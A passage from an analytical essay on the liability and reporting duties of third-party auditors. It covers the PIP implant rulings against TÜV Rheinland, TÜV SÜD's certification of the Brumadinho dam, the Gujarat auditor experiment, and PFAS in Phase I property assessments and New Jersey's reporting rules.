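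One of the court's reasons was that a notified body may face a claim from the manufacturer if it is too strict, so if patients can't sue it for being too lax, it has a financial incentive to approve doubtful devices. The court did not find that TÜV Rheinland had been careless, and sent the case back to Nuremberg for a decision on the facts.

No German claimant is known to have won in the end. TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023) reports that German courts decided in the company's favour more than 240 times and that courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain also rejected claims. The last German case ended with a judgment in Darmstadt in September 2023.

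### The French courts find two

In November 2013 a commercial court in Toulon ordered TÜV Rheinland to make provisional payments of €3,000 each to 1,700 women. Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence later cleared the company. In October 2018, however, the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, ordered a new trial.

In February 2021 the Aix court, ruling in another case, held TÜV Rheinland liable. The court's press release (justice.fr, 2021) describes an "obvious" mismatch over several years between the amount of gel PIP bought from its only authorised supplier and the number of implants it made. The Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) also applied *Schmitt* and found against TÜV Rheinland in May.

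On 25 May 2023, the Cour de cassation (2023) upheld the Paris court's finding of liability. It accepted two sets of facts as warning signs. The first was that from 2002 PIP had bought too little approved gel for the implants it was making, and none in 2004. The second was that the auditors had found serious and recurring faults in how PIP sterilised implants, tracked incidents that harmed patients and handled complaints. The auditors had also been unable to check a complaints database that PIP set up in February 2006.

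TÜV Rheinland objected that comparing the gel PIP bought with the implants it made was far more than a simple check of orders. PIP bought eight gels from the same supplier and made several products. An auditor would have had to separate out one gel, calculate how much each year's implants needed and allow for stock and cancelled orders. TÜV Rheinland argued that this was an extra investigation, which *Schmitt* required only after a warning sign, so its result could not be that warning sign.

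This objection is logically sound but unpersuasive here, because PIP bought too little gel for years and the auditors had checked raw materials by examining purchase orders. It would have been persuasive if PIP had bought slightly too little in a single year. A manufacturer that makes gel implants all year and buys no gel must have a large stock or another source, and an auditor can ask which without calculating anything.

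The company also argued that PIP had corrected the faults in its quality system, and that none of them concerned the gel. A sterilisation fault is weak evidence that a manufacturer is using the wrong silicone. But under *Schmitt* the evidence only has to suggest that the device may fail some requirement, and the resulting check may uncover a different problem. The Paris court found that a surprise visit would certainly have exposed the industrial gel, because PIP took special care to hide it only during audits.

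The Cour de cassation also upheld the liability of TÜV Rheinland's French subsidiary, whose staff had taken part in the audits, played down the faults they found and recommended that PIP keep its certificate. The subsidiary had grown close to PIP and even set the notified body's fee. The claimants could sue over the subsidiary's breach of contract under the French rule that campaigners have suggested using for factory workers.

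The Paris court had limited the certifier's liability to the period from September 2006 to April 2010. The Cour de cassation found this inconsistent with the same judges' finding that the shortage of gel was visible earlier. It sent that part of the case, a claim by a Bulgarian distributor, to the appeal court in Lyon. In January and June 2024, the Cour de cassation again ruled on the certifier's liability for failing to make inspections that could have revealed the defect (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025, *Product Liability and Safety 2025*).

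The German and French courts applied the same European rule to different facts. In Schmitt's case, both sides agreed that TÜV Rheinland had not regularly looked at business records, and her lawyers argued that it should have. In France, the court had found that the auditors did look at purchase orders, so the claimants could argue that the auditors had seen the evidence. The French ruling did not depend on the foreign regulators' warnings that the German court had rejected. These differences may not fully explain the different outcomes, since the Darmstadt court dismissed the last German claim four months after the French ruling.

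The courts also disagreed about whether patients could rely on the CE mark. The Bundesgerichtshof thought patients could not place special trust in it, because every class III device must have it. The Cour de cassation accepted that the mark inspires confidence, even among patients outside the EU, and upheld compensation for women in countries such as Venezuela and Colombia.

### The 2017 Regulation makes the checks compulsory

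After the fraud came to light, the European Commission advised notified bodies to make unannounced audits, for which there was no established practice. According to Medtech Insight's *EU Court Ruling Throws Confusion On Need For Notified Body Unannounced Inspections*, the ruling in *Schmitt* then created doubt about whether notified bodies had to make them. Within months of the ruling, the EU adopted the Medical Devices Regulation, which has applied since May 2021. Wery (2017), in *Voici le nouveau cadre juridique pour les dispositifs médicaux*, linked the regulation to the implant scandal.

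| Check | 1993 directive | 2017 Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine audits | Periodically, with no fixed interval | At least once every 12 months |
| Unannounced audits | The notified body "may" make them | At least once every five years, at random |
| Testing devices | Where necessary, during an unannounced visit | A sample from production or the market, as part of unannounced audits |
| Materials in class III devices | No specific check on quantities | Tests of essential materials and, where appropriate, a comparison of quantities bought with devices made |

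Under the Regulation, notified bodies must make these checks even if they have no reason to suspect the manufacturer. The comparison of quantities is the one that could have exposed PIP. A manufacturer could get past this comparison by buying the right amount of approved gel and reselling it, but tests on the finished implants might then reveal the substitution. Even at only one surprise visit every five years, PIP would have had to get through at least one undetected during the roughly nine years it sold defective implants.

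The Regulation imposes part of the duty to check that the judges in *Schmitt* had declined to read into the directive. Lawmakers could do this because the fraud had shown them which checks were missing. An auditor facing an unfamiliar danger doesn't know which checks are missing, so they still depend on noticing warning signs.

### What the case means for harms outside the scope

TÜV Rheinland's job included checking that PIP followed its approved design and quality system, and PIP violated both by using industrial silicone. The directive did not generally require the methods that would have found the fraud. The case is therefore about how hard an auditor must look for a problem the standard covers, and it creates no duty to report harms outside the standard.

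A locked fire exit at PIP's factory would have endangered workers, but *Schmitt* would not have obliged the auditors to act on it, because it would not have suggested that an implant failed the directive's requirements. New evidence that the approved gel was toxic would have obliged them to investigate. The directive also contained a general requirement that devices must not endanger patients, so even a manufacturer that followed its approved design perfectly might have failed to comply. A broad safety clause like this makes many unlisted dangers possible breaches, so the duty to investigate covers them too.

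The German argument about incentives applies more widely than the ruling on evidence. A certifier that refuses a certificate over a danger outside the standard is especially exposed to a claim from its client, and it runs little legal risk by staying silent. But the Bundesgerichtshof used that argument to support a claim for breaching existing duties. The court left open whether a notified body might ever owe patients more care than the legislation requires, because the insurer had not argued that TÜV Rheinland did.

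## The Brumadinho dam: a certificate signed despite doubts

In 2018, engineers at the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a testing group based in Munich, declared a mining dam in Brumadinho, Brazil, stable. Four months later, the dam collapsed and killed 270 people. TÜV Rheinland could argue that PIP had deceived its auditors, but the engineers at Brumadinho had the evidence against the dam's stability in their own notes and calculations.

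### How a tailings dam fails

Mining companies crush ore to get the metal out, which leaves tailings, a wet waste of sand and mud. A tailings dam holds this waste in place. The mining company Vale owned Dam I, a tailings dam at the Córrego do Feijão iron ore mine near the town of Brumadinho. Its builders had raised it in stages, setting each new dike partly on tailings that had settled behind the old one.

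Tailings can bear weight as long as their grains press against one another. If water fills the gaps and something disturbs the grains, they tend to pack more closely, but the water can't get out fast enough. The water then carries the load, the grains lose contact, and ground that looked solid starts to flow. Engineers call this liquefaction. To check for it, they calculate the dam's strength in the "undrained" condition, which assumes the water has no time to escape.

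The calculation yields a factor of safety, which is the strength resisting a slide divided by the load driving it. If the tailings along the most likely slip surface can resist 1,090 tonnes of force and the weight above them pushes with 1,000, the factor is 1.09 and the dam stands. But if the tailings are 10% weaker than the engineers estimated, they can resist only 981 tonnes and the dam fails. At a factor of 1.3, the same mistake would leave 1,170 tonnes of resistance, and the dam would still stand. Engineers estimate the strength of a whole dam from a limited number of tests, so they can easily be wrong by 10%.

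### What the auditors recorded

TÜV SÜD's engineers sent Vale a 126-page safety audit on 20 August 2018. *English-Language Summary of the Last Safety Audit of the Failed Dam* (Emerman, 2019) lists the faults they found. Cows had damaged most of the internal drainage tubes, plants had clogged others, and siphons were upside down. Mud in the drain water suggested that the dam was eroding from the inside. Earlier audits had mentioned these faults, but Vale had not corrected them. TÜV SÜD's subsidiary had already reported drainage problems in March 2018, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *TÜV SÜD criminal investigation in Germany (re role in Brumadinho dam collapse)*.

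Some readings from the piezometers, which measure water pressure inside a dam, implied that the water stood above the dam's surface. Other readings were missing, and some exceeded the level that should have put the operators on alert. The auditors tried to correct the inconsistencies but failed. They also found that none of the inclinometers, which detect movement inside the dam, had been installed correctly. Nobody had studied the foundation before construction, so the auditors could not tell what might trigger liquefaction.

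The stability calculation depended on piezometer readings that the auditors considered unreliable, but they still reported the factor of safety to two decimal places, as 1.09.

They told Vale about all of this and recommended repairs, better pumping, a study of the ground downstream and new instruments to detect tiny movements in the soil. They went further than the auditor at Jensen Farms, who had noted the plain wash water without asking anyone to change it. But they also concluded that the dam was stable against liquefaction, and Insurance Journal (2019) reports that they found it met the minimum legal requirements.

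### How 1.09 came to count as stable

TÜV SÜD employees had known for about a year that the dam had a liquefaction problem, according to the BBC's *Brazil dam*, which draws on emails and documents that investigators seized. Vale had hired the company in December 2017 to assess the problem and suggest solutions, and one solution failed the following June. Experts whom Vale consulted had recommended a factor of safety of at least 1.3 in the undrained condition, but TÜV SÜD's analyses gave lower values.

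In May 2018 one of its Brazilian engineers emailed colleagues that the dam would probably not reach 1.3. In that case, the engineer wrote, they could not, strictly speaking, sign the declaration of stability, and without it the mine would have to stop work at once. The engineer expected Vale to pressure them, as it always did, and ask whether they would sign anyway.

The auditors signed after changing their method. In the August audit, they used average values for the strength of the saturated tailings and compared the result with a threshold of 1.05 instead of 1.3. According to the passage justifying this, which Emerman translates, researchers had found that Spencer's method, the procedure the auditors used to calculate the factor, sometimes gives an answer slightly above or below the exact one. A factor above 1.05 allows for that error, so the auditors judged that 1.09 was enough.

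This reasoning is flawed because the 1.05 threshold allows only for errors in the calculation, not for errors in its inputs, such as the strength of the tailings or the height of the water. The auditors had just explained how little they knew about the water. Using average values adds to the problem, because a slide can begin where the tailings are weaker than average. Emerman concludes that the auditors had claimed only that the factor was above 1, meaning that the dam was not already failing.

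| Factor of safety | Where it comes from | Loss of strength that would bring the dam down |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | Threshold in the 2018 audit | 5% |
| 1.09 | The audit's result for Dam I | 8% |
| 1.3 | Experts' recommendation to Vale | 23% |
| 1.5 | Canadian guidelines that Emerman cites | 33% |

TÜV SÜD also had a commercial reason to keep Vale happy. According to the BBC, TÜV SÜD's contracts with Vale at and around the site were worth €4 million. Under one of them, the company advised Vale on the same problem it had to assess as an auditor, so refusing to certify the dam would have meant admitting that its solutions had not worked. American rules for accredited food auditors avoid this conflict by forbidding auditors to help choose a correction.

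### Whether Brazilian rules set a minimum

TÜV SÜD's main defence is that its declarations complied with Brazilian law at the time. That depends partly on whether the law required a particular factor of safety for liquefaction. The BBC refers to an "official safety level" that the dam failed to reach, which suggests that the law did require one.

The documents suggest that Brazil's national technical standard, NBR 13028 of 2017, did not set a minimum safety factor of 1.3 for peak strength in the undrained condition. After the collapse, the National Mining Agency issued a resolution whose Article 5, reproduced by ANM (2020), requires the auditor to calculate safety factors using that standard, international standards and good engineering practice. The article also requires a factor of at least 1.3 for undrained peak strength, which the agency would hardly have needed to add if the standard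 already contained it. The 2018 auditors took their threshold from research on calculation methods, not from a rule, which is consistent with this reading.

So the rules probably named the hazard but let the engineer choose the safety margin. The "official" level the BBC reported may be the 1.3 that the engineers and Vale's experts were using, which the engineer also called the minimum in the email. If so, 1.09 broke no numerical rule, and TÜV SÜD's defence is stronger than most news coverage implied.

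But the same discretion would have protected the engineers if they had refused to sign. They could have insisted on 1.3 without inventing a requirement, because the law required their professional judgement and experts recommended that figure. Such a rule also depends on engineers giving their real judgement. An engineer who sincerely believes that 1.09 is enough may be careless, but one who thinks the dam should not pass and looks for a method that will pass it is closer to the accountants in the Continental Vending case, who knew about the looting when they certified the accounts. The email suggests that the engineers did the latter, but it dates from before the final analysis, and they may say that the new method changed their minds.

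### What refusing to sign would have done

The dam collapsed at 12.28 pm on 25 January 2019 and released about 12 million cubic metres of tailings, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *TÜV SÜD lawsuit in Germany (re role in Brumadinho dam collapse)*. The mine's offices and canteen were downstream, and many of the dead worked there. Some sources give the death toll as 272 because they include two unborn babies.

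Nobody at Brumadinho had a visible warning like the cracks people saw in Rana Plaza's columns the day before that building collapsed. A drone filmed the dam a week before it failed, and the video showed no sign of distress. Liquefaction can destroy a dam's strength within seconds, so the calculation was probably the clearest warning anyone would get.

The auditors had put their warnings in a long technical report to Vale, which had already failed to carry out earlier recommendations. A refusal to sign would have been harder to ignore because, according to the engineer, work at the mine would have had to stop, whether or not anyone at Vale read the full audit.

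An auditor who is worried but unsure can also withhold a signature without breaching any confidence, and needs less proof to do so than to make an accusation. The engineers might have felt they had to show that the dam was about to fail before calling for an evacuation, and they couldn't show that. But they needed only to say that they had not been able to establish that the dam was stable to refuse the declaration. The readings were unreliable and there was no study of the foundation.

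The weakness of refusal is that the client will try to avoid it, because a mine that stops work loses money every day. This explains the pressure the engineer expected from Vale. The client can also look for another engineer who will sign, and the public may never learn that the first one refused. Legislators could close that gap by requiring any engineer who declines to certify a dam to notify the regulator and give reasons. Refusal would also have left the dam standing with the same weak tailings inside it. Its benefit would have been moving people out of the way during the four months before the collapse.

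### The civil case in Munich

In October 2019 the municipality of Brumadinho and six relatives of one victim, the 30-year-old Vale engineer Izabela Barroso Câmara Pinto, sued TÜV SÜD AG, the German parent company, in Munich. More than 1,100 people joined them in February 2022. There are now over 1,500 claimants, including more than 100 children who lost a parent, and they are seeking about €600 million, 150 times the value of the contracts with Vale. In 2018, however, the income from those contracts was certain, while a lawsuit was only a possibility.

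The court held three days of hearings in May 2026. Although the case is in Germany, Brazilian law governs liability, just as the Canadian courts applied the law of Bangladesh to Rana Plaza. A court-appointed expert, Jan Peter Schmidt, explained Brazilian rules on environmental and civil liability, and the judges announced that they would hear witnesses and a technical expert. The claimants' lawyers, Pogust Goodhead, welcomed this as a sign of rigour in *Brumadinho dam collapse claim progresses following three days hearing in Munich* (2026). It is a modest success for the claimants, because the judges would have had little reason to order evidence if they thought the claim was bound to fail in law, but they have not decided that it will succeed.

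The hearings resumed on 2 December 2026, with further sessions set for 3 and 10 December. The court planned to question two Brazilian engineers and a German one. It wants to know what data the German engineer had and whether the data were enough to judge the dam's stability, according to Antenne Bayern's *Münchner Prozess um Dammbruch mit 270 Toten geht weiter*. This matters because the claimants have sued the parent company rather than the subsidiary that certified the dam. *Vedanta*, the case about the Zambian mine, involved a similar question.

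The first witness, a Brazilian engineer who is also facing criminal proceedings in Brazil, testified that colleagues regarded the German engineer as something like a superior. In *Unfall*, Knauth (2026) reports the account of Jan Erik Spangenberg, a lawyer for the claimants, that the Brazilian staff had doubts and gave the German engineer a presentation, and that the decision to certify the dam came immediately afterwards. If the judges accept this, the parent company will find it hard to describe the certificate as a purely local decision. But Spangenberg is arguing for one side, and the timing alone doesn't establish what the German engineer said or knew.

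The claimants must also persuade the court that refusing the certificate would have saved lives. They argue that the authorities would have evacuated communities and that people would not have gone into the mine. The email about stopping work supports their argument, though Vale might have found another certifier.

TÜV SÜD denies liability. In 2021 its lawyer Philipp Hanfland told the court that "it is the operator of the dam who is responsible for its stability", quoted in Engineering News' *Germany's TÜV Süd 'shirking responsibility' over 2019 Brazil dam burst, court hears*. In an earlier statement, TÜV SÜD said that the declaration described the dam's condition when the document was sent to Vale, and pointed to the "very comprehensive" report that came with it.

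Vale had the main responsibility. It owned the dam, knew about the broken drains and did not repair them, and it has agreed to pay about €6 billion in damages. But Vale's responsibility does not rule out the certifier's, and a certifier would have little purpose if it could always answer that safety was the owner's job. The point about the report is better, since TÜV SÜD did warn its client. However, Vale needed only the declaration to keep the mine open, and the people below the dam had no reason to read the report.

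No judgment is imminent, as the technical experts had not delivered their reports by late November, according to the news agency KNA's *Schadenersatzprozess gegen TÜV-Süd wegen Staudammbruch geht weiter* (2026). But the litigation had already led TÜV SÜD to stop offering dam safety inspections by 2021. If other careful firms did the same, mine owners would have fewer auditors to choose from, and the ones left might be those that worry least about being sued.

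### The criminal proceedings

Sixteen people who worked for Vale or TÜV SÜD went on trial in Belo Horizonte, Brazil, on 23 February 2026. The charges include environmental crimes and 272 counts of homicide, according to ECCHR's *Criminal trial opens in Brazil against Vale and TÜV Süd employees* (2026). ECCHR, the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights, is a campaign group in Berlin that supports the victims' families.

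Five bereaved Brazilians and two campaign groups filed a criminal complaint in Germany in October 2019. Munich prosecutors have been investigating a German TÜV SÜD manager on suspicion of negligent homicide since 2019. In May 2026 they said they expected to finish the investigation by the end of the year or early 2027. By 1 December they had charged nobody. ECCHR's *Brumadinho-Dammbruch* warned that day that the limitation period will end in January 2029.

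These cases give an individual engineer a good reason to refuse to sign, and something to tell a client who is pushing. A company can treat damages as a business cost and may have insurance, but an employee who signs under pressure may go to prison. That risk could also make engineers unwilling to certify old dams at all, even reasonably safe ones.

### Auditors chosen and paid by the plants they audit

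Neither one engineer's email nor a high pass rate like the one at Primus can show how common such pressure is. Finding out requires comparing auditors' reports with independent measurements, and then seeing whether the reports become more accurate when the auditors no longer depend on their clients.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment run with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Polluting plants there had to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a different system for 2009 and 2010. The rest continued to hire auditors as before.

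The new system changed several things together:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not pick a lenient one.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, so a plant could not withhold payment.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust from chimneys). Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, which honest mistakes would not explain. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems in the same period became more truthful only at the plants where the rules had changed, so the false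 reports were evidently not due to a lack of skill. The plants under the new system also cut their emissions.

This is strong evidence that auditors who depend on their clients can report falsely on a large scale, at least where the regulator rarely checks. It is weaker evidence about which part of the remedy works, because the researchers changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once. Random assignment and repeat measurements might each do little without the other. Random assignment would also be harder to arrange where few people have the necessary skills, as with large dams, or where evaluators rely on AI companies for access to the models they test.

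Gujarat had fixed numerical limits, and auditors in the experiment reported numbers just inside them. Similarly, if Brazilian law had required a factor of safety of 1.3 at Brumadinho in 2018, an engineer under enough pressure might have chosen assumptions that produced 1.31. That minimum would still have helped, because another engineer can expose a false 1.31 more easily than a debatable judgement that 1.09 is enough.

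The parts of the Gujarat system would probably have different effects on whether auditors report harms that no clause covers. Auditors who don't fear losing the client are freer to mention a danger outside the standard. But the repeat measurements and the bonus for accuracy covered only pollutants on the official list. An auditor who noticed an unlisted chemical running into a ditch would have earned nothing extra for reporting it and would not have been marked down by an inspector for leaving it out.

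## PFAS in property assessments: a pollutant the standard left out

Consultants who assess land for buyers in the United States also work from an official list of pollutants. Until July 2024, the list did not include any PFAS (per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances), a large family of industrial chemicals used in non-stick pans, waterproof clothing and firefighting foam. PFAS last for decades in soil and water. The people who wrote the consultants' standard knew about PFAS and decided that an assessment did not have to mention them.

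### What a Phase I assessment is for

CERCLA, the 1980 federal law also known as Superfund, can make the owner of contaminated land liable for cleaning it up even if someone else polluted it long ago. The law protects some owners who did not cause the pollution: buyers who had no reason to know about it, owners whose land it reached from next door, and buyers who knew about it but meet certain conditions. Winston & Strawn's *Proposed Changes to ASTM Standard for Phase I Environmental Site Assessments* (2021) explains that, to qualify, these owners must have made "all appropriate inquiries" before the purchase.

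Buyers usually meet that requirement by commissioning a Phase I environmental site assessment. A consultant studies old maps and records, interviews people who know the site and inspects it for signs that hazardous substances or petroleum have escaped. Slides from the Maryland Department of Planning's *ASTM Phase I Standard* (2022) describe the investigation as non-intrusive, so the consultant does not drill or take samples. If the site's history suggests contamination, the buyer can pay for a second phase that includes testing.

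Consultants follow a standard from ASTM International, a private standards body. ASTM published the current version, E1527-21, in November 2021, according to Downey Brand's *New Phase I Environmental Site Assessment Standard Makes Strides* (2022). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) recognised it from 13 February 2023 and accepted the 2013 version for another year, as JD Supra reports.

A Phase I consultant examines land rather than an organisation, and usually works for the buyer, who may have to pay for a clean-up. So the buyer has more reason to want bad news than Jensen Farms or Vale did. But a buyer anxious to close the deal may still prefer a short report, and the consultant doesn't work for the neighbours who drink from nearby wells.

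### How the standard left PFAS out

A task force of consultants, lenders and lawyers spent almost two years deciding how the standard should treat PFAS. The 2013 version had left consultants unsure what to do about chemicals that were not on CERCLA's list of hazardous substances, according to Mondaq's *EPA Adopts New ASTM Standard for Phase 1 Environmental Site Assessments*. The new version puts such chemicals outside the scope until they are listed, so the consultant does not have to discuss them. Katten's *New ASTM Standard for Phase I Environmental Site Assessments Takes Legal Effect* calls this arguably the most significant clarification in the standard. PFAS became a "non-scope consideration", like asbestos, radon and wetlands, which the consultant assesses only if the client asks.

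There is a good argument for tying the standard to the list. Buyers commission a Phase I to get a legal defence against liability for hazardous substances as CERCLA defines them. Assessing anything else would cost the buyer money without strengthening that defence. A fixed list also stops consultants from competing on price by looking for fewer chemicals.

But the standard already covers petroleum, which CERCLA excludes from its definition of hazardous substances, so the committee could have made another exception for PFAS. Some regulators had also acted before the EPA. New Jersey set groundwater limits for one of the chemicals, PFNA, in 2018, and for the two best known, PFOA and PFOS, in June 2020. Maybury's *Per and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances (PFAS) Update* gives the limits as 14 nanograms per litre for PFOA and 13 for PFOS. A Phase I report on a New Jersey property could therefore comply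 with the standard without mentioning PFAS, even if a well next to the property exceeded the legal limit for PFOS.

### Three choices for the consultant

A consultant could ignore PFAS and still follow the standard, and the client could use the report to qualify for the federal defences. But PFAS might already be hazardous substances under state law, as Foley & Lardner's *Why You Should Pay Attention to the Revised, Broadened ASTM Standard* points out, and people were increasingly suing over them. The client might learn of these risks only after buying the land. The consultant could then point to the standard, but the client might reply that any competent consultant would have mentioned firefighting foam at an old airfield.

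Lawyers generally advised buyers to add PFAS to the assessment as an extra. JD Supra's *Purchaser Protection* recommended this wherever a buyer suspected that someone had used PFAS on the property, and Trimbach, in *Users of Phase I Environmental Site Assessments Should Be Aware*, suggested deciding whether to include PFAS when agreeing on the scope of work. The client paid more and might learn something that spoiled the deal. The consultant earned a larger fee or, if the client declined, had a record of the offer. The Rana Plaza plaintiffs similarly argued that Bureau Veritas should have offered its client a wider audit. A Phase I consultant could make such an offer more easily, because the standard listed PFAS as an option and the client had less reason to suspect a sales pitch.

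Without charging for it, the consultant could also add a sentence stating that fire crews used foam here for years, that such foam often contains PFAS, and that this assessment did not investigate them. The sentence might annoy a buyer who needed a clean report to show a lender, and a seller who lost the sale might complain.

A consultant who found firefighting foam in a site's records had clear reason to suspect PFAS and should at least have mentioned them. If nothing in the site's history suggested PFAS, a general offer to add them to the assessment was enough, because a warning in every report would soon have become boilerplate.

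### What the federal listing changed

In April 2024 the EPA added PFOA and PFOS to CERCLA's list of hazardous substances, and the rule took effect that July. According to Saul Ewing's *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s CERCLA Hazardous Substance Designation*, this was the first time the agency had used its own power under CERCLA to list a chemical rather than relying on lists made under other laws. The EPA can do so if a substance "may present substantial danger" to public health, welfare or the environment when released. It cited the two chemicals' known health effects, persistence, mobility and build-up in living things, according to Kelley Drye's *PFOA and PFOS Are Upheld as CERCLA Hazardous Substances*.

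Previously the EPA could treat the two chemicals only as "pollutants or contaminants", which limited its powers and often left the public to pay for clean-ups. Crowell & Moring's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Designation of PFOA and PFOS as CERCLA Hazardous Substances* explains that the agency can now recover its costs under strict, joint and several liability. The EPA therefore need not prove carelessness and can pursue one party for the whole bill. Water utilities, landowners and others who pay for a clean-up can also sue the responsible parties, according to Chemical Processing's *Court Upholds EPA’s PFOA, PFOS Superfund Designation*.

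The listing also moved PFOA and PFOS from optional to required in every Phase I assessment on the day the rule took effect. ASTM did not have to amend its standard, because the standard refers to an official list. The drawback of relying on that list is that consultants had to wait for the EPA, which acted four years after New Jersey.

The rule covers only PFOA and PFOS, including their salts and structural isomers (molecules with the same atoms in a different arrangement), according to Frantz Ward's *D.C. Circuit Upholds PFAS Superfund Designations, Raising Liability Considerations for Manufacturers*. There are thousands of PFAS. PFNA and GenX, a replacement for PFOA, are still not on the federal list, even though New Jersey has clean-up standards for both.

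Industry groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce challenged the rule in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. The waste industry's trade association also sued, complaining that the rule exposed its members to liability (Quinn, 2026, *Judges reject waste sector challenge to EPA’s PFAS hazardous designation*). In February 2025 the court paused the case so that the new Trump administration could review the rule, and that September the EPA decided to keep it. On 18 August 2026 all three judges upheld the rule, finding that the EPA had estimated the costs reasonably (Holland & Knight, 2026). The listing will stand unless the full appeals court or the Supreme Court reverses the decision (Williams Mullen, *EPA’s PFAS Hazardous Substance Designation Survives Challenge*), or Congress or the EPA changes the rule.

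### One fire-training site, assessed twice

Suppose a fire brigade trained on a plot of land for thirty years, lighting fuel in a pit and putting out the flames with foam containing PFOS. For the last few of those years, it used a newer foam made with other PFAS. A developer commissions a Phase I in 2022 and buys the land, then sells it in 2025 to a second developer, who commissions another Phase I. Both consultants have the same records and see the same pit.

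| What the consultant learns | Phase I in 2022 | Phase I in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Crews burned fuel in the pit | Must assess | Must assess |
| The older foam contained PFOS | Optional extra | Must assess |
| The newer foam contained other PFAS | Optional extra | Optional extra |
| The training building contains asbestos | Optional extra | Optional extra |

The 2022 report could recommend testing the soil for fuel without mentioning foam. Those tests would not have detected PFOS, so the first developer could have paid for them, received good results and bought land with contaminated groundwater. The 2025 consultant has to report that PFOS has probably escaped, and the second developer can test for it, ask for a lower price or walk away. Laboratory methods for PFAS usually measure many of these chemicals at once, so a test for PFOS would probably reveal the newer foam as well. If the brigade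 had used only the newer foam, the 2025 report could still leave it out.

The first developer is in the worst position. It now owns, or used to own, land contaminated with a listed substance. It can argue that it made every inquiry the law then required, but JD Supra's article had warned that following E1527-21 would not necessarily protect buyers from liability for PFAS if the EPA listed them. One sentence about the foam in 2022 might have led it to test the groundwater before buying.

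The neighbours faced the same danger at the time of both assessments. Either report would go to the developer who commissioned it, and the ASTM standard gives the neighbours no right to see it.

### New Jersey's duty to call the state

New Jersey has a stricter rule for the people who oversee clean-ups. Since 2009 the polluter or landowner has had to hire a licensed site remediation professional, who directs or reviews the work and certifies that the site meets the state's requirements. The legislature copied the idea from Massachusetts. Archer's *New Jersey Site Remediation Reform Act Makes Major Changes to Clean-Up Process* describes the professionals as stepping "into the shoes" of the state's Department of Environmental Protection. They depend on their clients for their fees, as the Brumadinho engineers did, and they may end up certifying work they directed.

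The State of New Jersey's *Site Remediation Reform Act* makes public health, safety and the environment the professional's "highest priority". It also creates a specific duty to report. The duty arises when a professional "obtains specific knowledge" of a condition that, in their independent judgement, is an immediate environmental concern. Under the definition that the State of New Jersey adopted in 2019, that means one of four things:

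- confirmed contamination of a drinking-water well above the state's groundwater standards;
- confirmed contamination that has entered a building or confined space and made the air harmful, or has damaged essential underground services;
- confirmed contamination that could cause acute harm to anyone who touches, swallows or inhales it;
- any other confirmed contamination that poses an immediate threat to the environment or to public health and safety.

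The professional must immediately call the department's telephone hotline and tell the person responsible for the clean-up, first orally and then in writing. The FDA's rule for accredited food auditors requires them to notify the regulator before the client, whereas in New Jersey the professional may speak to the client first but can't wait to see what the client does. The client can't prevent the call by marking the information confidential, because the Act's confidentiality clause exempts disclosures required by law. Dismissing the professional doesn't end the duty either, and the Act prohibits retaliation.

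The duty also extends beyond the job the client is paying for. *LSRP Discharge Reporting Obligations* (2015), from the professionals' own association, LSRPA, describes the duty as unambiguous and treats sites where the professional is in charge the same as other sites. A state checklist, NJDEP's *Immediate Environmental Concern (IEC)*, tells professionals to call "whether or not the IEC is related to the site". So a licensed professional who saw a test result showing a contaminated well while doing a Phase I for a buyer would apparently have to call the state. This would be rare, because a Phase I involves no sampling and the contamination must be confirmed.

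A separate clause covers non-urgent discharges of hazardous substances. Before 2019, it applied to contaminated sites for which the professional was responsible. Now a professional hired for any part of a site must report a discharge they know about anywhere on it. A client can no longer avoid having a leak reported to the state by hiring the professional to work only on a tank elsewhere on the site.

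### Unlisted chemicals under the New Jersey rule

The Act defines contamination to include pollutants as well as listed hazardous substances, so the duty to report an immediate concern does not depend entirely on a list. Similarly, NJDEP's *Contaminants of Emerging Concern Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) tells professionals that they have the same responsibilities for emerging contaminants such as PFAS as for any other contaminant. The person responsible for the clean-up must deal with even an unlisted PFAS if they have reason to believe it poses a risk. At every clean-up site, professionals must also consider whether PFAS are present, though they need not always take samples.

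If the fire-training site were in New Jersey, a professional who found PFOS above 13 nanograms per litre in a neighbour's well in 2022 would have had to call the hotline at once. The checklist would then have required bottled water for the neighbour within five days. But a Phase I report on the site that year could have omitted the foam.

The rule works less well for a chemical without a groundwater standard. The professional would have to rely on the last item in the definition and decide that the threat was immediate. PFAS mostly do their harm over years of drinking contaminated water, so a cautious professional might decide that the threat was not immediate. New Jersey has reduced this problem by extending its lists. Its hazardous substance list has grown from three PFAS to more than 200, according to Ramboll's *New PFAS regulations in New Jersey*, so the duty to report discharges now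 covers them. On 15 June 2026 the state also adopted final clean-up standards for PFNA, PFOA, PFOS and GenX, according to ECOS's *New Jersey Finalizes PFAS Cleanup Standards*.

### Penalties for staying silent

The licensing board can fine a professional up to $10,000 for a first violation of the Act and $20,000 for each later one, and can suspend or revoke the licence. A professional who purposely, knowingly or recklessly breaks the Act commits a crime punishable by a fine of $5,000 to $75,000 a day, imprisonment or both.

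In practice the fines are likely to be smaller. The New Jersey Site Remediation Professional Licensing Board's *Using Categories of Misconduct and Applying Board Discretion* (2022) puts failure to report an immediate concern in the most serious of three categories, with a starting penalty of $4,500 and a usual maximum of $10,000. The board can increase the penalty if people remained exposed because the professional did not report. Revealing a client's confidential information without authority is in the least serious category, with a starting penalty of $500. The starting penalty for wrongly staying silent is therefore nine times the penalty for wrongly disclosing, though a professional who reports may still lose the client.

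### How the duty has worked

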